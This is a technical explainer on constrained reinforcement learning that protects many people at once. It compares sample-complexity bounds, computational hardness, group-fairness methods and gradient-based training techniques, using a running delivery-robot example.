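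The algorithm rounds the multipliers to a grid because it uses the same samples to choose a policy and to judge it. If a harmful route happens to look safe in the samples, the algorithm is more likely to choose it. The estimates must therefore be accurate for every policy the algorithm might choose. Rounding keeps the number of these policies finite, since each grid point has one best policy. If each multiplier can take 1,000 values, the grid has a million points for two people and 10³⁰ for ten.

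By the union bound, the chance that any of these policies is badly misjudged is at most the number of grid points times the chance for a single policy. The chance for a single policy falls exponentially as samples accumulate, so the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of grid points, which is itself proportional to n. Protecting ten people therefore takes five times as many samples as protecting two, even though the grid is 10²⁴ times larger.

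### Where the cube comes from

The appendix to Buckley and colleagues' paper shows that the additional n² in the strict case comes from a safety margin. The union bound contributes one factor of n, as before. In their discussion, however, they attribute the additional n² to the union bound, and they suspect that it isn't necessary.

To keep estimation errors from pushing anyone over a limit, the algorithm lowers each limit by Δ. This reduces the reward by about Δ times the sum of the multipliers. If each of the n multipliers might be as large as U, the sum might be nU, so Δ has to be of order ε/(nU) to keep the loss of reward to about ε. The estimates have to be accurate to within Δ, so the number of samples grows as 1/Δ², which includes a factor of n².

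But the multipliers can't all be large at once. Let π_0 be a policy that stays under every limit by ζ. At the best prices, no policy's penalized reward can exceed the best reward within the limits, V*, so

V_r(π_0) + ζ Σ_i λ_i ≤ V*

and the sum of the multipliers is at most (V* − V_r(π_0))/ζ. This doesn't contain n. For the delivery robot, π_0 always takes route C, and the bound is (5.5 − 2)/1 = 3.5, which is exactly the sum of the multipliers 2 and 1.5. Buckley and colleagues have a lemma that bounds the same sum, but their choice of Δ doesn't take advantage of it.

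The relaxed bound is enough to remove the n². If the relaxed algorithm runs with every limit lowered by ε′ and a permitted error of ε′, harm exceeds the lowered limits by at most ε′, so everybody stays within their real limit. The reward falls by at most ε′ because of the error and by about ε′ Σ_i λ_i because of the lower limits. To keep the total loss below ε, ε′ has to be about ε/(1 + Σ_i λ_i). The strict guarantee therefore takes about (1 + Σ_i λ_i)² times as many samples as the relaxed one, and the total is linear in n. For the robot, the ratio is 4.5², or about 20.

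### Ten people and a thousand people

Two earlier bounds in Buckley and colleagues' comparison grow more slowly with n than the cube. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, studied the relaxed case for episodes of H steps. They make the estimated model accurate for every possible policy, not only for those on a grid. After that, each person adds just one more quantity that could be wrong, and the number of samples is

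(256/ε²) |S|² |A| H³ log(12(n + 2)|S||A|H/δ)

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. The number of people appears only inside the logarithm, but the number of states is now squared.

For strict feasibility, the method in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) also tightens every limit slightly, but it updates the policy from sampled transitions without building a model. Its bound on the data needed grows linearly with n and as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁵ for the best earlier method with zero violation. Cutting the error ε to a tenth takes 100 times the data under the new bound, instead of 100,000 times. A later paper with nearly the same title, *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), covers policy-gradient training, which also works for neural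 networks. Its bound grows as n⁴/ε⁴.

The table shows how much each bound increases when the number of protected people rises from one to ten or to a thousand, with the Slater margin held fixed. The first row depends on the task, and the figures assume 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a 5% chance of failure.

| Bound | Growth with n | 10 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues | log n | × 1.09 | × 1.38 |
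| Relaxed, Buckley and colleagues | n | × 10 | × 1,000 |
| Strict, Bai and colleagues | n | × 10 | × 1,000 |
| Strict, Buckley and colleagues | n³ | × 1,000 | × 1 billion |
| Strict, policy gradient | n⁴ | × 10,000 | × 1 trillion |

All of these are upper bounds, so only the lowest one that applies matters. In the relaxed case, Buckley and colleagues' bound is lower than the older one until there are roughly as many people as states. Beyond that point the older bound is lower, and adding another person barely raises it. In the strict case, Vaswani and colleagues calculate that Bai and colleagues' bound is worse than their own by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), and add that it depends on other quantities that may be large. With γ = 0.99 that factor is 100, which the n² outweighs once there are more than ten people.

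The bounds show how the data requirement grows with the number of protected people, but they are a poor guide to how much data to collect. In the 100-state task from the table's first row, guaranteeing a reward within 0.05 of the best takes about 77 trillion samples for one person and 107 trillion for a thousand, which is more than any designer would simulate for a task of that size.

Newer work has sharpened the theory for a single constraint but has not addressed the dependence on n. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, have the agent learn from its own episodes instead of a simulator. The number of episodes is of order |S||A|H³/ε² in the relaxed case and |S||A|H⁵/(ε²ζ²) in the strict one, so learning online is about as easy as learning from a simulator. They leave multiple constraints to future research. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal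 Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, treat tasks that run forever without discounting, and find that zero violation again multiplies the data needed by a factor of 1/ζ². Liu, Yang and Vaswani prove a lower bound with the same factor for tasks that a small number k of features can describe. For these tasks, k² replaces the number of state-action pairs, so the data needed does not depend on the number of states. These lower bounds all concern a single constraint, and it is not yet known whether strictly protecting n people takes n times the data.

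Sharing data also stops working when the designer has to learn the harms from the people affected. Vaswani and colleagues assume that the designer already knows the harms, on the grounds that they are easier to learn than the transition probabilities. That is reasonable for one cost function, but the designer can't learn from a simulator how much a blocked driveway bothers each resident. If each of a thousand residents has to rate 50 situations, the designer needs 50,000 ratings, and collecting them may well take more work than any other part of protecting the residents.

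### Another person can shrink the margin but never widen it

The factors in the table hold ζ fixed, which is generous. Each new person adds one more gap between harm and limit, so a policy's smallest gap stays the same or falls. This is true of every policy, and therefore also of the margin:

max_π min(gap_1, …, gap_n, gap_{n+1}) ≤ max_π min(gap_1, …, gap_n)

Suppose a third resident lives on route C, suffers a harm of 1 on each trip there and has a limit of 1. Always taking route C still leaves the first two residents a gap of 1, but it leaves the third none. The robot now does best by taking A and B on a sixth of trips each and C on the rest. Each resident's expected harm is then 2/3, so the margin falls from 1 to 1/3.

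Dividing by ζ² makes the strict bound nine times larger, and going from two people to three multiplies n³ by 3.4, so the bound grows by a factor of about 30 in total. Yet person 3's limit doesn't change the solution. No lottery can break it, because the robot can't take route C on more than 100% of trips. The best policy is still to take A and B on a quarter of trips each, and the true multipliers still add up to 3.5. The bound grows because the algorithm isn't given the true multipliers and uses ζ to calculate how large they might be. A smaller margin means it has to allow for larger ones. A designer who notices that no lottery can break a person's limit should leave that limit out.

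When a limit binds, the additional data is harder to avoid. If route A did ten times as much harm to person 1, the rescaled margin would fall to a tenth, as shown earlier, and the strict bound would rise a hundredfold. The relaxed bound wouldn't change, because it doesn't contain ζ. Where people can tolerate a harm slightly above its limit, requiring only relaxed feasibility may save more data than any improvement to the algorithm.

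The margin is usually unknown at the start. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate it to within a factor of 2 with about |S||A|/((1 − γ)³ζ²) additional samples. When ε is small, this is far fewer than the strict bound requires.

### Computation grows faster than data

After collecting the samples, the algorithm trains on the estimated model in rounds, each of which solves one ordinary MDP. In Buckley and colleagues' theorems, the number of rounds grows with the number of protected people, n, as n² in the relaxed case and n⁴ in the strict one. Ten people therefore require 100 times as many rounds as one person in the relaxed case and 10,000 times as many in the strict case. For a thousand people, the factors are a million and a trillion.

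The n² comes from adjusting all n multipliers by gradient steps. The number of rounds depends on the squared distance from the starting multipliers to the right ones times the squared size of each step, and both can grow with n. In the strict case, the proof also requires an error n times smaller, which multiplies the number of rounds by another n². The margin ζ matters even more here than it does for data. The strict theorem states that the number of rounds is proportional to 1/ζ², but its proof gives 1/ζ⁴, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' count for one constraint. At that rate, halving the margin requires 16 times as many rounds.

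Much of this growth comes from the update rule. Vaswani and colleagues remark that their algorithm works with any rule for the multipliers whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Multiplicative weights, a standard choice, fixes a total budget for the multipliers and shifts it towards the people with the largest excess by rescaling each multiplier. The number of rounds it needs grows only with log n. The budget must be at least the sum of the true multipliers, and as shown above, the margin limits that sum however many people there are.

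### Limits that must never be broken

Protecting a second person can also make it hard to find any acceptable policy, let alone the best one. This is true under *anytime constraints*, which require that a person's running total of harm never exceed the limit, whatever happens by chance. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that randomising doesn't help here, because some deterministic policy within the limits always earns at least as much reward. With one limit, finding the best policy is NP-complete even with a single state and two actions. With two or more, finding any policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard.

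Suppose route C is closed and the robot has six deliveries to make. They do harms of 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 to whichever resident's route the robot takes, and each resident's total must never exceed 5. The harms add up to 10, so each resident has to bear exactly 5, and the robot must split the list into two parts with equal sums. This is easy with six deliveries, since 3 + 2 and 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 both equal 5. For long lists of large numbers, it is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. If the limits applied only to expected harm, the robot could meet them by tossing a fair coin before every delivery to choose the route.

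*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the first efficient algorithm for approximating the best deterministic policy, which helps designers who want to avoid lotteries. Finding the best one exactly had been known to be hard for nearly 25 years. The algorithm gets as close to the best reward as the designer likes in polynomial time, for both limits on expected harm and anytime limits. But the hardness result for two people means that it can't extend to exact anytime limits for several people unless P = NP.

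### Protecting exponentially many groups

Some designers want to protect groups rather than individuals, and there can be far more groups than people. Suppose a delivery service serves older people only on the south side of a street and younger people only on the north side. Older and younger people receive equal service overall, and so do the two sides, but older people on the north side receive none. To prevent this, a designer has to protect the intersections of groups as well. Twenty yes-or-no attributes produce about a million combinations.

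Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, handle such numbers without listing the groups. In their model, each state has attributes, and a group g is a set of states, with g(s) = 1 if state s belongs to it and 0 otherwise. When the agent earns a reward in a state, every group that contains the state receives it too. The agent maximises its total reward subject to a floor α for every group:

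V_g(π) = E[Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) g(s_t)] ≥ α

They treat training as a game between a learner and a regulator. In each round, the regulator puts a weight C on one group, and the learner finds the best policy with rewards in that group's states multiplied by 1 + C. The regulator then looks for the group that has fared worst under the learner's policies. This is primal-dual training with all the weight on one constraint at a time. The final policy is the average of the learner's policies.

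Most of the saving comes from the regulator's search. The regulator keeps a running total of the reward the agent has collected in each state. It adds random noise to these totals so that small changes don't make its choice jump from group to group. It then calls an *optimisation oracle*, a separate program that finds the group whose states have the lowest combined total. If the groups are all possible unions of neighbourhoods, for example, the oracle could work with the neighbourhoods without listing the unions.

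When the states are few enough to list, the result is within ε of the solution after a number of rounds equal to the larger of

32 C² |S|⁶ / ε² and (2 C² / ε²) log(2|G|/δ)

where |G| is the number of groups. Only the second term contains |G|, and it practically never decides the matter. A set of |S| states has at most 2^|S| subsets, so log |G| is at most 0.7|S|, far below |S|⁶. Additional groups are therefore free in this bound, but doubling the number of states multiplies the rounds by 64.

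For tasks with too many states to list, Eaton and colleagues add noise only at the states in a *separator set*, which contains, for any two groups, at least one state that belongs to one group but not the other. If each group consists of all states that have certain chosen attributes, such as "older" and "north side", a separator set needs only one state per attribute. That state has every attribute except that one, so it belongs to exactly the groups that don't require the missing attribute. Twenty states are therefore enough to distinguish the roughly one million groups that twenty attributes can define.

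With a separator set of size k, the number of rounds grows as k^1.5 log |G|. If there are k attributes and 2^k groups, the number of rounds grows as k^2.5. Going from 10 attributes to 20 raises the number of groups from about a thousand to about a million, while the number of rounds increases less than sixfold.

This rate relies on two oracles. One solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in each round, and the other finds the worst-treated group, which can be NP-hard when groups are defined by combinations of attributes. Eaton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on running both efficiently. For groups without a small separator set, they have only a simpler algorithm, FairFictRL, in which each side responds to the average of the other's past choices. It eventually converges, but can be exponentially slow in the worst case.

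Many of the million constraints may also be redundant. Rewards in this model are never negative, so a group receives at least as much as any smaller group inside it. The states with all 20 attributes belong to every group. If the reward from those states alone meets a common floor, every other group meets it too, and one constraint can replace the million. The large number of constraints matters only if the floors differ, which Eaton and colleagues' method allows.

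### An experiment with three groups

Eaton and colleagues tested FairFictRL on a small network in which an agent moves between nodes or stays where it is. The network imitates social networks in which well-connected members attract more connections. They divided the nodes into three groups, with a reward per step of 0.1 for nodes with one or two connections, 0.2 for nodes with three, and 0.3 for nodes with more. An agent without constraints therefore went to a well-connected node and stayed there.

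The experiment then required every group to receive an average of at least 0.04 per step. The regulator ran each policy for 500 episodes to estimate what the groups received, and used a weight of 25. After a few rounds, all three groups were above this minimum and stayed there. The agent spread its time almost evenly over the nodes, except that it visited one node much more often because that node was the only member of the second group.

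Ignoring travel, a floor of 0.04 requires the agent to spend 40% of its time with the first group (0.4 × 0.1) and 20% with the second (0.2 × 0.2). Spending the remaining 40% with the third group gives an average reward of 0.20, instead of 0.30 without the floor. The highest floor the agent can meet is about 0.055. Meeting it takes all of the agent's time, every group receives the same amount, and the average reward falls to about 0.16. In Eaton and colleagues' trade-off curve, total reward also fell as the floor rose, and the groups' rewards moved closer together until they were equal.

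The experiment is a fair check that the game finds sensible policies. It provides little evidence about large numbers of constraints, because three groups are easy to list. The groups also didn't overlap, so there were no intersections to protect. The experiment used the algorithm that lacks a polynomial-time guarantee, so the fast rates for a million groups have no experimental support yet.

The final policy is a mixture, so the error cancellation described earlier can hide individual policies that badly violate a floor. Eaton and colleagues propose counting only shortfalls, but their formula applies to the mixture's average shortfall, after the cancelling has happened. They note that the change doesn't affect which mixtures satisfy the constraints, so the delivery robot's best lottery would still pass. To rule it out, the designer would have to apply the formula to each policy separately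 before averaging.

### Do individual bystanders fit this model?

A bystander can be modelled as a group with one state, such as the stretch of road outside their house. But every group that contains a state gets the same reward there, which is also the reward the agent maximises. The delivery robot's problem doesn't fit this model, because on route A the robot gains in the same states where person 1 loses. Group membership is also all or nothing, but two neighbours on the same lane may suffer different amounts from the same blocked driveway.

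Separator sets also don't help when each group is a single state. Two such groups differ only on their own two states, so a separator set must contain at least one of those states. Because this holds for every pair, the set can leave out at most one resident's state, and a thousand residents need a set of at least 999 states. The number of rounds then grows as n^1.5 log n instead of a power of log n.

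The game itself carries over more easily. Eaton and colleagues point out that it works for any constraints that are linear in the mixture of policies, as limits on expected harm are. With a separate harm function for each person, the regulator can add up each person's harm over the same simulated trips and raise the penalty for harming whoever is furthest over their limit. A thousand people require a thousand sums per round, which is trivial for a computer. An oracle would be useful only for much larger populations whose harms follow a common formula. For example, if harm depended only on the distance between the robot and a person's home, the regulator could search a map for the worst-affected address without checking every resident.

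## Why does training a neural network get harder as constraints are added?

The bounds in the last section assume that each round of training finds the best policy for the current multipliers. With a neural network, training rarely finds that policy. Training improves the policy in small steps, each in a direction estimated from a batch of recent episodes, and with n people each step has to account for n harms as well as the reward.

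### What each person adds to the work

To reduce harm, a training method has to identify which actions led to it. Most methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict the harm that will follow from each state. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains one critic for the reward and one for each cost, so giving each of a thousand people a separate cost would require 1,001 critics.

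Each person also has a multiplier, and the multipliers affect one another. When λ_1 rises, the delivery robot moves trips to route B and λ_2 starts to rise too, so a step size that suits one person may not suit the next. Lim and Yoo show how sensitive training can be to the multiplier settings, even with only three constraints. They adjusted the multipliers with a feedback controller that responds to the current excess, the accumulated excess and the latest change, and tried 30 combinations of settings with five random seeds each. Only a narrow range of settings, such as a weight of 0.001 on the accumulated excess, kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. They tried five values for that weight, and if each of ten people needed a separate choice among five values, there would be almost ten million combinations.

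Separate limits allow the same policies whatever unit each person's harm is measured in, but the units change the path training takes to reach them. Suppose the robot records person 2's harm in seconds instead of minutes. One trip on route B then exceeds the limit by 180 instead of 3. With the earlier step size of 0.25, λ_2 rises to 45 and the worth of route B falls from 8 to −10,792, whereas in minutes it would fall to 5. Dividing each person's harm by their limit removes this problem, since every limit is then 1 regardless of the unit.

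Training can become unstable when some people's costs are much further over their limits than others'. Lim and Yoo trained a simulated two-legged robot, Cassie, under six constraints. At first, its tilt and height costs were about 30 times their limits, while other costs, such as energy use, had weak gradients. They compared their method with the policy update from SDAC, which *CORMA* (2026) describes as using all the constraint gradients together to bring an unsafe policy back within the limits. The mismatch in scale made SDAC's calculation unstable, and it gave almost no weight to the constraints that most needed correcting.

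Rare harms make estimates of each person's risk noisy. Suppose each of a thousand people has a 1% chance of harm per episode, the limit is also 1%, and the agent updates its policy after every 100 episodes. In a typical batch, about 366 people suffer no harm and about 264 suffer it at least twice, although everyone's risk is the same. Training then lowers the first group's multipliers and raises the second group's because of chance alone. Larger batches reduce the noise but slow training.

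### Gradients that agree and gradients that conflict

The gradient of person i's harm points in the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises that harm fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers it fastest. The cosine similarity of two people's gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

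Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call two constraints redundant if their similarity is at least a threshold κ, and conflicting if it is at most −σ. In their example, a self-driving car must stay in its lane, avoid collisions and keep above a minimum speed. In the situation they draw, staying in lane and avoiding collisions are redundant, while staying in lane and keeping above the minimum speed conflict.

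These labels describe the current policy and can change during training. Suppose the delivery robot's network has one adjustable score for each route and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula.

| Route probabilities (A, B, C) | Harm to each person | Similarity of the two gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 1.8 | −0.94 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 1 | −0.14 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

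In the first row, the gradients conflict almost completely, even though the robot could satisfy both people by taking route C. The robot rarely takes C at this point, so the fastest way to reduce person 1's harm is to move trips from A to B. A small step in that direction raises person 2's harm by 0.94 units for every unit it lowers person 1's. If the robot adds the two gradients with equal multipliers, they mostly cancel. The combined step leads towards C, but it lowers each person's harm by only 6% as much as a step along that person's own gradient would.

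Redundant gradients have the opposite effect. Suppose ten people live on route B and each suffers a harm of 4 per trip. One trip on B raises all ten multipliers by 0.75, which lowers the worth of B from 8 to −22. The robot then avoids B for several rounds, although the limits allow B on a quarter of trips.

### Gradient shaping, step by step

Yao and colleagues' method, gradient shaping, removes both kinds of overlap before each policy step:

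1. Put the N constraints in random order and compute the similarity between their gradients.
2. Start a candidate set with the first constraint.
3. Go through the others in order. Add a constraint if it is neither redundant nor in conflict with any constraint already in the set, and skip it otherwise.
4. Pick one constraint from the set at random. Multiply its gradient by its multiplier and by the size of the set divided by N, and use the result as the harm part of the policy step.

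They compared this with three simpler rules. The first adds up all the gradients, each weighted by its multiplier. The second samples a single constraint at random, an idea taken from the CRPO algorithm. The original CRPO has no multipliers and switches between improving the reward and reducing a violated cost, so the comparison tests a modified version. The third follows only the constraint with the largest excess.

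In the Car-Circle task, a simulated car earns reward for driving around a circle. It incurs separate costs for crossing a boundary, going too fast and going too slowly. The results below are averages over four standard learning algorithms, and the last column gives the highest of the three costs relative to its limit.

| Rule for the policy step | Reward | Highest cost ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|
| Add all gradients | 22 | 2.9 |
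| Sample one constraint | 213 | 1.4 |
| Follow the largest excess | 5 | 2.7 |
| Gradient shaping | 197 | 0.72 |

A car trained by adding the gradients together hardly drove the circle and still broke its limits. Yao and colleagues explain that conflicting gradients trap the policy near its starting point, because any move away causes a strong push back toward it. Kim, Hong and colleagues warn that agents with several conflicting rewards can get trapped in the same way. Random sampling escapes the trap but can neglect a constraint outnumbered by redundant ones.

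The advantage of gradient shaping was less consistent elsewhere. With one of the four algorithms, gradient shaping's highest cost on Car-Circle was 1.18 times the limit. On a similar task with a ball and only two constraints, adding the gradients gave a slightly lower highest cost than gradient shaping (1.03 times the limit against 1.10) and nearly as much reward (238 against 250). In Car-Goal, where a car has to reach a target, gradient shaping's reward fell from 30.6 to 2.2 when the minimum-speed constraint was added, because the policy stayed within its limits but learned little of the task.

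Yao and colleagues also tested the ball task with increasing numbers of constraints. Gradient shaping performed about equally well throughout, while adding the gradients and following the constraint with the largest excess both failed to learn safe policies. But the added constraints had speed thresholds and boundaries similar to the existing ones. The experiment is therefore a good test of removing near-duplicate constraints, which next-door neighbours might have, but not of protecting many people who are harmed by different actions.

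### When the skipped constraint is a person

Skipping a redundant gradient may do little harm, since the step for one neighbour also helps the other, but skipping a conflicting one leaves someone unprotected in that step. With the robot at 45% A, 45% B and 10% C, gradient shaping keeps only one resident's gradient, and the step raises the other's harm, which is already over the limit. The random order gives each resident the same chance of being kept, so over many small steps the swings between A and B largely cancel and leave a weak push towards C.

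People who are outnumbered have less protection. Suppose person 1 lives alone on route A, ten people live on route B, and σ is 0.5. Near the best lottery, where the similarity is −0.14, the candidate set always contains person 1 and one of the ten, so person 1's gradient has an even chance of being used, compared with one in eleven under random sampling. But at 45% A and 45% B, person 1 conflicts with all ten and enters the set only by coming first in the random order, which also has a one in eleven chance. The method therefore has no advantage over random sampling when both routes are over their limits.

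The scaling in step 4 makes this worse, because a set with one member out of eleven shrinks the step to an eleventh. Person 1's multiplier can compensate, since it keeps rising while the limit is broken, but the correction then comes in rare, large jumps. A larger multiplier never makes person 1 more likely to be selected, because selection depends only on the directions of the gradients.

Yao and colleagues' convergence theorem also weakens as the method skips more constraints. With η as the step size and T as the number of steps, the average squared length of the shaped gradient is at most

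(V_c(start) − V_c*) / (ηT) + G² (N_R + N_C) + ηG²L / 2

V_c(start) is the cost at the start, V_c* is the lowest possible cost, G is the largest length of any constraint's gradient, and L is the limit on how sharply the gradients can change. N_R and N_C are the average numbers of redundant and conflicting constraints skipped per step. More training shrinks only the first term.

The middle term makes the guarantee empty as soon as the method skips an average of one constraint per step. The shaped gradient is one constraint's gradient, possibly scaled down, so its squared length can't exceed G² anyway (leaving the multipliers aside, as the theorem does). Yao and colleagues say the leftover error can help the policy escape a poor local optimum. Even a gradient of zero wouldn't prove that any stakeholder's limit is met, because training can also get stuck above a limit.

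### Keeping every limit in the calculation

Lim and Yoo's method, LOCU, handles overlapping gradients without choosing one person at random. It first sets aside limits with so much slack that the next step can't break them. It then groups nearly parallel gradients, measuring similarity by their effect on the policy's action probabilities rather than on its raw parameters. LOCU uses these groups only to build a stable set of coordinates, and it still enforces each remaining person's limit when it calculates the step.

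If some limits are broken, LOCU looks for a direction that lowers every violated cost at once. For the robot at 45% A and 45% B, that direction leads straight towards route C. Adding the gradients gives the same direction, but they partly cancel and leave only a small step, while LOCU takes a full-sized one. LOCU also avoids breaking limits that currently hold. These properties are exact only for very small steps, and LOCU is not guaranteed to reach the best policy.

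In tests with tight limits or many redundant constraints, LOCU met every limit and lost about 21% of its reward. Competing methods lost between 13% and 49% and often broke limits. The largest test gave Cassie 18 constraints, made up of the six original ones and two looser copies of each. LOCU met all 18 by the end of training and kept its reward.

Meeting these 18 constraints is still far from protecting 18 different people, because any policy that meets the six strict limits also meets the 12 looser ones. By the end of training, LOCU was enforcing an average of 4.9 constraints per step. Grouping those with nearly parallel gradients left an average of 2.8 distinct constraint directions.

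LOCU also drops constraints whose gradients are close to zero, to keep the calculation stable. Between 20% and 40% of the way through the same test, it dropped an average of 3.2 of the 18 constraints for this reason. If a person suffers a severe harm very rarely, the gradient of their constraint may be almost zero in most batches, so this rule could remove their constraint from the calculation even while their true risk is too high.

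Training time was a smaller obstacle. Going from two constraints to nine lengthened LOCU's training on the ball task from about 17 minutes to 25. When Lim and Yoo rewrote the program to process constraints in parallel, going from six to 15 added only 25 seconds. Training with a thousand people would be harder, because the program would have to compare 499,500 pairs of gradients. Each gradient contains one number for every parameter in the policy network, so for a network with a million parameters, a thousand gradients would contain a billion numbers.

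### Projections, penalties and incentives

Another approach is projection, which moves the policy to the nearest one that satisfies the constraints. *Multi-constraint reinforcement learning in complex robot environments* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a method called FPMCO and introduces Safe Constrained Isaac Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for testing it. According to the publisher's announcement (Frontiers Journals, *Multi-Constraint Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Environments*, 2026), FPMCO splits the problem into smaller ones and uses projections to satisfy each set of constraints. It needs only first-order gradients, which reduces the computation per step. The announcement reports higher rewards than existing algorithms under multiple constraints, but doesn't give the reward values or the number of constraints.

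Lim and Yoo point out a weakness in an older method that projects onto one limit after another. The result depends on the order of the projections, and each one can shorten the step. If two people's gradients conflict, correcting for person 2 can undo part of the correction for person 1, so the last person in the order is best protected.

Sun and colleagues' method, FCPO, combines small policy steps with a penalty on each unit of harm above a limit. As shown earlier, a large enough penalty doesn't change the best policy, and for the robot any penalty above 2 is enough. Each step's problem has a solution even when the current policy is unsafe, so training can start from any policy. In the exact version of the procedure, a policy that is within every limit stays within them as its reward improves.

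If the starting point is unsafe, the theorem guarantees only that the total excess will not rise. The robot could therefore move from an even split between A and B to 75% A. As with the sum of the slacks, this would shift harm from person 2 to person 1 without changing the total.

Sun and colleagues formulate FCPO for any number of constraints but report experiments with a single cost and a limit of 25. FCPO had the highest reward in all eight tasks, including a swimming task where it earned 147 and the next best method earned 45. Its average cost was within the limit in six tasks, but was 30 and 31 in the other two, both navigation tasks. Some trials exceeded the limit even in tasks where the average cost did not. In one such task, the average was 13.7 with a standard deviation of 23, which is possible only if some trials exceeded 25.

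Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add a small bonus for staying below a limit. If x is a person's harm minus their limit, the penalty is ηp(x), where η now sets the strength of the penalty and

p(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and α(exp(x/α) − 1) if x < 0

Below the limit, p(x) is negative and acts as a bonus that levels off at ηα. This smooths the change at the limit, where ordinary penalties switch on abruptly and can destabilise training. It also rewards the agent for reducing harm that is already acceptable, which a plain limit doesn't do.

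The delivery robot is a counterexample to Hazra and colleagues' theorem that the best policy doesn't change if η is at least the largest multiplier. With η = 4 and α = 0.5, the robot's best policy causes expected harms of about 0.65 and 0.51 instead of 1, and its reward falls from 5.5 to about 4.1. The bonuses also add up across people. If ten people live on route B, the robot's best policy is never to take it, although all ten limits allow it on a quarter of trips.

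The benchmark experiments again use one cost limit of 25 per task. With α = 0.5, two simulated walking robots stayed within the limit and earned a reasonable reward. With α = 0.1, they earned more but often exceeded the limit. Another experiment tested the method with several cars driving together, but it compared the cars' combined reward, so it doesn't show how well the method would protect separate bystanders.

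Lim and Yoo's 18 constraints, six of them distinct, are therefore the most that any of these newer papers reports. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) presents a more recent method with stronger theory. It proves that when reward and safety conflict, each update raises the reward and lowers a measure of risk, given exact gradients and a suitable fixed step size. But that measure combines all the constraints, so a lower value doesn't by itself rule out an increase in one person's harm.

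### Merging people into groups

A designer can reduce the number of constraints by treating similar people as one. This loses no protection if their harms always rise and fall in proportion. If a trip on route B does ten residents between 4 and 5 units of harm each, and all have a limit of 1, a single constraint for the resident who suffers 5 protects all ten. The gradients of their harms are parallel for every policy, so the designer can merge their constraints permanently. Similar gradients under one policy aren't enough to justify this, because they may differ under another.

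Merging constraints has greater drawbacks when people are harmed at different times. Suppose each daytime trip on route B does 4 units of harm to a resident at the front of a building, and each night trip does 4 to a resident at the back. Separate limits of 1 allow daytime trips 25% of the time and night trips another 25%. A limit of 1 on the average of the two residents' harm would let the robot make all of these trips in the daytime, doubling the harm permitted to the front resident. A limit of 1 on the harm to whoever is harmed most in each trip would protect both residents but halve the number of trips on B.

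### Sharing one cost network

The designer can instead keep every limit and use one critic for everyone. This network can have a separate output for each person, or take a description of the person, such as where they live, as an extra input. It then applies what it learns about the environment to everyone, so its estimates for someone who is rarely harmed benefit from data about their neighbours.

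The network may also underestimate how much people differ. If training minimises the average prediction error over a thousand people, each person's error has a weight of only one thousandth. Suppose a blocked driveway causes 1 unit of harm to most residents but 4 to person 1, who uses a wheelchair. If the description doesn't mention the wheelchair, the network will predict a harm close to 1 for person 1, and the policy won't learn to avoid the driveway strongly enough.

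The designer can reduce the damage by updating each multiplier from the harm measured in actual episodes instead of the network's prediction. Person 1's multiplier then keeps rising until the measured harm is within the limit, even if the critic underestimates it. This requires a separate harm measurement for each person, but not a separate network.

One can also train a single critic on the penalized reward, r − Σ_i λ_i c_i, because the problem is an ordinary MDP when the multipliers are fixed. The number of networks then doesn't grow with the number of people. But the critic's predictions go out of date whenever a multiplier changes, and with a thousand multipliers, some are always changing. A single critic also can't separate one person's gradient from another's, so neither gradient shaping nor LOCU can use it to identify whose interests conflict.
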